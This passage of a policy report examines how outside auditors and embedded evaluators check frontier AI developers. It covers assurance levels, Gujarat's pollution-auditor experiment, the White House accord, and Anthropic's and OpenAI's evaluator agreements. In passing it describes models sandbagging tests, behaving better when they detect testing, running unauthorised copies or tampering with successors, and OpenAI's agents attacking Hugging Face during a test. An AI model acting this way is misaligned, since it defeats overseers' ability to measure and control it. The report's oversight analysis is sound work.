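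In November 2024 the US Justice Department went further, asking the judge in its search case against Google to make the company sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money, and the department dropped the request in March 2025.

Partners have good reason to limit their formal rights while regulators are watching. Google's contract caps its stake in Anthropic at 15%, according to Nolan, and court papers from the search case showed that Google had no board seat or board observer. Amazon would own 23.6% if it converted all its notes, but it can't convert them while it owns more than 12%. It chose not to waive that limit for the listing.

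This caution has mixed effects on safety. It makes it harder for a cloud company to pressure a developer through its board to move faster, but it also discourages the company from asking for a veto over dangerous releases, since a veto could look like control. Cloud companies still have commercial leverage over developers, which they mostly use in private.

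## Outside auditors and what makes them independent

Unlike a cloud company, which can withhold chips from a developer, an auditor can withhold only a favourable report. Auditors change what a developer does when other people act on their findings, or when the developer expects that other people will.

### What counts as an audit

People in the AI industry use "audit" for several kinds of work, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates. An *evaluation* measures something, such as how often a model writes working code for a cyberattack. *Verification* confirms a particular claim, such as that the developer ran this test before release. An *audit* uses either or both to decide whether a company's statements are accurate or its practices meet a standard. An evaluation's score alone doesn't show whether the developer acted on the result.

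A *certification* is a formal statement that an organisation meets a published standard. It usually follows an audit and applies only to what the standard covers. Schellman's certificate for Anthropic, for example, concerns the company's system for managing AI, which sets out who is responsible for what, how staff assess risks and how they correct mistakes. A company can run such a system well and still release a dangerous model.

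In a consultancy review, a client pays for advice or an investigation, chooses the questions and decides who sees the answers. WilmerHale's investigation of Sam Altman's dismissal was closer to this than to an audit, since OpenAI's board commissioned it and the company published only a summary. Trouble starts when one firm plays both parts. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm which helped to design a developer's controls may not judge them objectively. (She runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assurance and would benefit from stricter rules about who may provide it.)

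### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer says that its new model can't reliably help anyone carry out a novel cyberattack, and that it followed its own release procedure when checking this. The first claim, about the model, needs different evidence from the second, about the company. An auditor starts by agreeing with the developer on what the audit will cover. The standard for judging the claims might come from a law, an industry body or the developer's own safety policy. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their tests and pass marks in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

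Auditors also need access to a version of the model with the safety filters switched off. In the public product, the filters may block every dangerous request, so auditors won't learn what the model could do if somebody got past them. To check the second claim, auditors need the release checklist, the records of the decision and interviews with the people who made it. Developers have good reason to fear leaks, but auditors can work on the company's premises or on laptops the company monitors. If a developer withholds something without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors already can.

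The auditor then gathers evidence by running private tests, repeating a sample of the developer's own tests and comparing what staff say with the records. The auditor also has to confirm that the model being tested is the one customers will get. Another danger is *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The developer must not train later models on the auditor's questions, or those models may pass because they have seen the answers.

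When the auditor has a draft conclusion, the developer gets a chance to correct factual errors. The final report should state what the auditor found, what the auditor left out, and how much confidence readers should have in the report. The board, executives and sometimes regulators get the full text. The public normally gets a summary or a redacted version.

An auditor can recommend a remedy but can't order one. If tests show that the model helps with cyberattacks, the developer decides whether to strengthen the filters, delay the release or dispute the result. The auditor can retest the model after a fix. A favourable conclusion can also go out of date quickly if the developer gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when one of them changes.

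### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far readers can rely on an audit. The dates in the table are their January 2026 estimates, and those for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
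| AAL-1: limited assurance | Typically a few weeks to a small number of months | Several versions of a model through a software connection, with safety filters on or off; a limited set of internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2: moderate assurance | Months, at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff across several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
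| AAL-3: high assurance | Several years for the lead auditor | The full workings of all models; continuous monitoring; any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; sites and staff at short notice, by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

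The main difference between the first two levels is that an AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what company staff say, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. Auditors try to rule out deliberate deception only at the two higher levels. Brundage and colleagues compare the highest level to checking compliance with an arms control treaty.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and think the developers of the most advanced models should aim for AAL-2 soon. They regard a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

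They estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels, with what they call very high uncertainty. A company worth $1 trillion can easily afford any of these. Developers will probably worry more that auditors will see their secrets and delay their launches. Many contributors to the paper work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, so they stand to gain if auditing grows, though they are also the people most likely to know what it involves.

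A careful auditor can assess one product or component correctly and still miss a danger elsewhere in the company. The developer's best-known product may be safe while a riskier model runs internally. Two components may be harmless separately but dangerous when connected. The developer may protect its public product well but leave its training computers open to thieves. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, a danger that even a fully accurate audit of ChatGPT could have missed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company.

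### How an auditor without power changes conduct

An audit makes it riskier for a company to lie. Suppose a developer would gain G by making a false claim about safety, would lose L if somebody exposed it, and faces a probability q of exposure. If its managers care only about money, they make the claim when

G > q × L

If a false claim is worth $100 million to a developer and exposure would cost it $500 million, a 10% chance of exposure means an expected loss of $50 million, so the developer still expects to profit from the claim. If an auditor raises the chance to 40%, the expected loss becomes $200 million, which is more than the claim is worth.

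The auditor affects only q, though. The loss, L, has to come from elsewhere and may be small. California's SB 53 prohibits the largest developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the fine is at most $1 million per violation, so most of the loss in the example would have to come from customers, lawsuits or a lower share price. This route also depends on the developer making a claim specific enough to be false.

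Other people can also act on an audit's findings. A board can demand repairs before a launch if its members receive the findings directly and are willing to upset the chief executive. Insurers that cover AI risks can charge less for a model that has passed, though Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude those risks. A regulator can open an investigation if it receives the report.

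Customers are a less certain source of pressure. As earlier sections described, they have trouble telling a safe model from one that merely sounds safe, and audits could help. A hospital could buy only from developers with an AAL-2 report, without hiring its own AI researchers. But the reports would have to be comparable, and customers would have to care about the risks they cover. Customers are less likely to care when the harm would fall on other people.

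Finally, an audit can strengthen the position of a company's safety staff. Another month of testing costs money and may find nothing, but an engineer can defend her request for it more easily if an auditor will soon ask about any tests the company skipped. This depends on whether auditors can speak to her without her manager present, and whether the company punishes her afterwards.

There is some evidence that outside testing leads developers to fix safety problems. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which British and American government testers found problems in unreleased models and the developers fixed them before release. These were mainly evaluations rather than audits of whole companies, and the testers worked for governments, which don't need the developers' fees.

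### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether fees matter comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 it has required many of its more polluting plants to have an outside firm audit them every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, and the results went to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, so plants had a strong reason to want a clean report. Auditors who wanted to be hired again had a reason to write one.

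Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

In the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so plants could not withhold payment. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants, in what the study calls *back-checks*. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

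Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't.

Some firms worked under both systems during the same period. They reported more honestly where the researchers had assigned and paid them, and kept giving false readings where the plants had. The same people, using the same equipment, reported differently depending on whom they had to please, so the false readings weren't mainly due to bad instruments or poor training.

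Plants in the new system also cut their average pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant. This modest reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The auditors had no more power than before, but the plants apparently expected the regulator to act on honest reports.

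The researchers changed three things at the same time: how plants got their auditors, who paid the auditors and who checked their work. Anyone copying the experiment therefore can't tell from the results how much each change contributed. Gujarat's regulator adopted one of the changes, random assignment of auditors, for its own audit programme in 2015.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers usually choose their own assessors and often pay them, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. AI assessors may be even more dependent, because they also need a developer's permission to see its unreleased models. An auditor who publishes a harsh report could lose both future fees and access to the models. Facebook's experience with PwC, described earlier, suggests that a narrow assignment can also keep problems out of a report, even when the auditor is honest.

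Other features of the Gujarat system are missing in AI. A plant's smoke has a legal limit and a standard instrument to measure it, while nobody has agreed how much help with a cyberattack is too much for a model to give. A model might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which isn't a concern when measuring smoke. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors to assign among them, whereas there are only a few leading AI developers and few firms qualified to audit them.

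That shortage makes ordinary independence rules hard to meet. In financial auditing, rules commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm whose only work was auditing the seven developers in this report, for equal fees, would get 14% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, which is realistic but concedes some independence. Many experts also own shares in developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

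Randomly assigning auditors wouldn't achieve much with two or three qualified firms, but central payment and back-checks could still work. Developers could pay into a common fund run by somebody else, and a second team could repeat some of each auditor's tests. At $1 million each, seven audits would cost $7 million, and repeating a fifth of the work would add about $1.4 million if costs rose in proportion. Persuading developers to show their secrets to a second group of outsiders would be harder than paying for the extra work.

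Brundage and colleagues call for progress by the end of 2026 in moving away from having AI developers pay their auditors directly. They would require this change only from AAL-3, an assurance level that isn't yet feasible. That seems too late, since the Gujarat auditors failed at a much simpler job.

### The White House accord

The most immediate source of new audits is the accord that President Trump signed with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team and "an independent external auditor or evaluator" each check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

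Amazon and Microsoft have not signed the AI accord. The signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by the January date. At some companies, the auditor may therefore start work before there is a minimum standard to audit against.

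Each developer chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. None of the accord's four layers includes publishing the auditor's findings. After a bad finding, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem, but the accord is voluntary and has no penalty if the company doesn't.

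Desai's main complaint is that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. For example, one could give an experienced team several months inside the company, while the other could buy a short review from a firm that had helped write the controls under review.

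The accord could still do some good. A board committee that has received a written warning can't easily claim later that it knew nothing, and the section on lawsuits explained how much that matters in a Delaware court. But shareholders can use the warning only if they find out about it. At a company that keeps its reports private, the accord helps directors who already want to act but does little for outsiders.

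### Audit rules in Europe and the American states

Developers sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

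The developer picks the evaluators, and the code has no central fund to pay them. Their reports go to the EU's AI Office with the developer's own account of the risks, while the public gets summaries at most. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to respond to a bad finding by demanding more information, requiring safeguards, restricting the model or fining its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue. But the code mainly calls for evaluations of models, so an evaluator could do the job properly without learning whether managers ignored the results.

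Illinois's frontier safety measure, SB 315, goes further than California's and New York's by including outside audits. California's SB 53 lets developers decide whether to use outside assessors, but they must disclose the extent to which they did.

Two California bills from the 2025–26 session, AB 1405 and SB 813, are more useful as designs than as law. The version of AB 1405 that the state Assembly passed in 2025 would have auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and take reports of misconduct. It would also limit auditors taking jobs with companies they had just audited. Companies would still hire their own auditors. The bill wouldn't itself require frontier developers to have audits, or stop them from releasing a model that had done badly in one.

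An early version of SB 813 would instead have rewarded developers for having their AI models certified by private bodies that the state's attorney general had approved. A certified developer would have had a defence if somebody sued over an injury. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar plan, which would protect certified developers from tort claims when customers misuse their models. A developer that failed certification would lose that protection but could stay in business.

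Ball wants several private bodies to compete, because nobody yet knows which methods work and a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He acknowledges that these bodies might attract developers by being lenient, so he would have the government oversee them. Even if the certifiers were honest, the liability shield would give a certified developer less financial reason to take precautions that the certifier hadn't thought of.

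### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would make outside review a national requirement for developers of the most capable models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that an independent organisation would have to determine whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. This is a harder question than whether the company follows its own policy, because a developer could follow a weak policy perfectly and still fail.

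Developers would also have to publish information about their models and report safety incidents. A negative finding would presumably put a developer at risk of breaking federal law, a much stronger consequence than any in the accord. But much would still depend on who chose and paid the reviewers. If developers did, they would have a legal need for favourable reports from reviewers they had hired, much as Gujarat's plants did.

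OpenAI supports the audit requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill. Its support makes sense commercially as well as on safety grounds, since a compulsory audit burdens its competitors equally and a single national rule might spare it from dealing with several states. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Illinois's audit provisions could therefore disappear before anyone learned how well they worked.

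In September Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

### Auditing without a standard

Brundage and colleagues admit that no accepted set of audit criteria is detailed enough for frontier AI. An auditor deciding whether a model's safeguards are "adequate" therefore has much less guidance than an accountant checking a balance sheet against rules that took decades to develop, and another auditor could reasonably disagree.

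Auditors don't need an agreed standard to answer some useful factual questions, such as whether the developer ran the tests it described, whether the model on sale is the one it tested, and whether managers overrode their own safety team. Similarly, the firms that companies hire to break into their computer systems find serious weaknesses without following a fixed checklist. An early standard for AI evaluators, AEF-1, covers the evaluators' own conduct, including disclosure of conflicts of interest and a rule that payment can't depend on the result.

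Without an outside standard, an auditor can check a developer against its own policy, but the developer can rewrite that policy. While Anthropic's pledge to pause training was in force, an auditor could have reported a failure to keep it. After February 2026, the same conduct would have complied with the new policy. Auditors can reduce this problem by reporting changes to the policy as well as compliance with it, so that readers notice when a company passes because it weakened its policy.

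### Credibility that a company hasn't earned

Worse, audits may make people trust developers who don't deserve it. In Gujarat, the regulator received audit reports showing that nearly all plants obeyed the particulate limit when most of them didn't. Without those reports, officials would at least have known that they lacked information. Investors in Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, also had audited accounts to reassure them.

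An honest audit can also mislead people when its findings are later overstated. An AAL-1 auditor might truthfully write that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A sales brochure might then describe the model as "independently audited for safety". Financial auditors have complained for years that the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, when the auditor promised something narrower.

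To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its assurance level, its exclusions and the conditions under which it expires. That should help regulators and large customers, who have staff to read the reports. It won't help the general public much, and developers will keep quoting the favourable sentence.

Readers who can't judge the tests have more reason to trust an auditor's report if the company didn't choose the auditor, if a second team has repeated some of the work, and if the auditor has published negative findings about other clients. The signatories of the White House accord can meet its terms with an audit that satisfies none of these conditions. Until they publish more than the accord requires, a developer's decision to hire an auditor is weak evidence that its models are safe.

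## Evaluators working inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI each promised in September 2026 to let such evaluators in, and by mid-November both had agreements with some. Embedded evaluators can only report what they found to the company, and perhaps the public, and can't stop a release or change a policy, so most of the bargaining was over what they could see and publish.

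### Why evaluators want to work inside

Outside evaluators used to receive a model when the developer had nearly finished it, often shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the worst risks. (Apollo tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, and it would get more work if developers accepted the argument.)

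Developers often use a new model for their own research long before they sell it. During that time, a model with goals its developer didn't intend could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Tests run shortly before release would come too late to catch this, just as they would have missed the attack on Hugging Face.

The danger also depends on a company's procedures. A model that is fairly safe at a company that monitors everything its agents do may be much less safe at one whose monitors miss some agents. An evaluator who can only send questions to the model can't tell how well the company monitors it. Models can also recognise a test and behave better during it, but a company's internal records show what they did outside tests.

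*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, makes a similar case and adds that a developer can show sensitive material to evaluators on its premises under tighter security. GovAI wants evaluators to cover at least how a developer monitors its agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models have the goals the developer intended. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating urgent findings.

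### What each side wanted

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and wrote that they should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access". OpenAI said days later that the evaluators should have editorial independence.

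Neither company had defined these phrases in a contract, and evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter that month. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. They asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators also need enough resources, and that their work may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

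The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Suggested safeguards included having a company employee watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time.

Satisfying both developers and evaluators is hard because the same fact can be a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a developer has found a way to make its models much better at AI research. The method would be valuable to a competitor, but an evaluator can't judge how fast the models might improve without knowing it.

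The companies' earlier terms had mostly protected their secrets. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

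### Ten days in October

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

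OpenAI's practice had been less standard. Besides the approval it required in June, OpenAI barred METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, from independently disclosing redactions when it let them examine its monitoring system that summer, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that METR had employee-like access and that the company could not veto what METR published. Anthropic could redact only information in narrow categories defined in advance.

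Anthropic may have changed its position partly because Amodei had publicly promised that there would be no editorial control. A contract that gave Anthropic control would have made him look dishonest once evaluators described it. In terms of the bargaining condition described earlier, the promise made it harder for Anthropic to refuse. The evaluators' letter probably made it harder still, since a developer would have struggled to find a respected evaluator willing to accept much worse terms.

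The concession was also smaller than it first appeared. Anthropic mainly wanted to keep technical details from competitors, while METR mainly wanted to state its conclusions honestly. Limiting redactions to defined categories gave each side most of what it wanted, and neither aim required Anthropic to approve whole reports.

Press coverage is a weaker explanation for the first shift, because Reuters published its story in the week of 12 October, after the shift had happened. Anthropic may have known the story was coming, though, and it was also 11 days from publishing the prospectus for its share sale. Or the demands of 5 October may have been an opening position that Anthropic expected to give up.

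### The agreements

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as the company's evaluators. NDTV carries Reuters' account, which describes three tiers of access, with only METR in the highest. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes much of that post, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each assessor's task.

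| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier: SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | Its findings without approval; it can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, highest tier: METR | Internal tools and systems, from company computers in its offices; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Similar rights to the middle tier |
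| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Agreed claims about whether models try to subvert their safeguards, for specific models and periods | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which models learn from rewards | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
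| OpenAI: Transluce, a research organisation | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour after training | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

METR has a team of six at Anthropic, and Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is much longer than a typical pre-release test, but GovAI wants assessment to be continuous. Apollo would need another agreement to examine a problem that first appeared in the fifth month.

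Which employees evaluators can talk to may matter as much as which documents they can read. Anthropic's staff can share information with METR, apart from the excluded categories, as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest others. If another employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

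Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the records don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't publish the claim, though it can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong, but it lets OpenAI decide whether some of the most useful tips can be published.

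Payment arrangements also vary. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI told assessors in 2025 that it would compensate them with money or subsidised computing power whatever they concluded. OpenAI is also providing the computing power for Apollo's tests.

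It is less clear what happens if a company wants an evaluator to leave early. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't make its examiners leave, and they work for an authority that can penalise it. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. It could leave and explain why, which would embarrass the company, but it would then lose access to the evidence it came to examine.

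### The first large redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested Anthropic's new terms within three weeks. The report examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

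The categories for redaction may be narrow, but they covered much of the important material in this case, because a report on how AI speeds up research is bound to contain details that competitors could use. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to put it together. Other experts who might have interpreted the evidence differently can't see it.

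METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so the report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The table lets readers know that the report's conclusions rest partly on trust. Under OpenAI's terms for the summer pilot, METR and Redwood couldn't have told readers this by themselves.

Whether Amodei has kept his promise depends on what counts as editorial control. Anthropic controls how much of METR's supporting evidence the public sees, but not METR's conclusions. SecureBio's findings still need Anthropic's approval, which is editorial control in the ordinary sense. Anthropic has said it may extend SecureBio's rights after the current review.

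### Whether OpenAI met its pledge

OpenAI's defenders can point to the access it has offered assessors, which includes unreleased models, versions saved partway through training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. Four organisations with different skills are involved, and OpenAI calls this a first phase. In a statement to NPR, carried in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the company said that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships.

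Critics compare the agreements with what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She also said that none can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read the company's messages would struggle to do the job.

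Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and praises OpenAI's choice of assessors, but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI tied its announcement to the White House accord, which requires only an independent auditor or evaluator, and didn't mention the stronger promise of 12 September. He thinks this looks like the company backing away from that promise.

The critics have the stronger argument for now. "Employee-like" access should at least let evaluators follow a lead to a colleague or a conversation that nobody approved beforehand, and Apollo can't do that. OpenAI can still meet the pledge by widening access later, since Altman doesn't appear to have given a deadline. Its reason for starting small is plausible, because any company would hesitate to open its private messages to four outside organisations at once. But Anthropic gave METR wider access a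 month earlier, so starting with more access was also practical.

### Evaluators with other interests

Anthropic said in October that its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. But in September it had chosen Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI subsidiary, Faculty, in charge of the assessments. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide reports, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

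Accenture's annual revenue is in the tens of billions of dollars, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic for its survival. But it helps businesses adopt Claude, which gives it a reason to want Claude to look safe, and a harsh report could annoy Anthropic. The evaluators' letter set a stricter rule, which Accenture seems to fail, that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Anthropic also chooses and pays Accenture, the same arrangement that produced so many false readings among Gujarat's pollution auditors.

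Goodfire's work at OpenAI raises a similar question. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Its findings could still make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more so than a public report would, but that wouldn't make the work an outside check on the company.

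METR avoids most of these conflicts by refusing payment, but it still depends on developers for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up for their privileged access. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

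Laws that required developers to admit evaluators would ease this pressure, especially if somebody else chose them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, while negotiating with evaluators, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation.

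OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in public, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

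The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

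Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach was. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have legal reasons for not publishing the evidence. But both sides connect the dismissals with communication between staff and outside safety organisations, though they disagree about whether the researchers did anything wrong.

In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three fired employees urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion between them and its own staff, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to reduce its work with METR. It has not done so, and METR was among the four assessors it announced in November. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

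Their other warning, that the dismissals would frighten former colleagues, is harder to check and may matter more. An engineer who has noticed a problem now has to decide whether telling an evaluator is worth the risk, and she may not know what OpenAI allows her to share. Such fear would reduce what evaluators learn even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. A written rule on what staff can tell embedded evaluators, with a promise not to punish anyone who follows it, would be a small burden on the company.

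### What evaluators have changed so far

The clearest account of a developer taking outside advice predates the embedded agreements. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone could download. OpenAI recognised that determined attackers could retrain such models to remove their safeguards, and that it couldn't recall the models after release. To estimate the worst case beforehand, it trained a deliberately dangerous version and asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method.

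The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent. For example, it added a new test of whether the model could help fix failed laboratory experiments. It declined to drop an older test that the model might have seen in training. OpenAI published the advice it had taken and the urgent advice it had declined, with its reasons. On the ladder of outcomes, this was a useful disclosure, along with changes in testing that OpenAI itself reported. The reviewers improved how OpenAI measured the danger, but OpenAI still decided whether to release the models.

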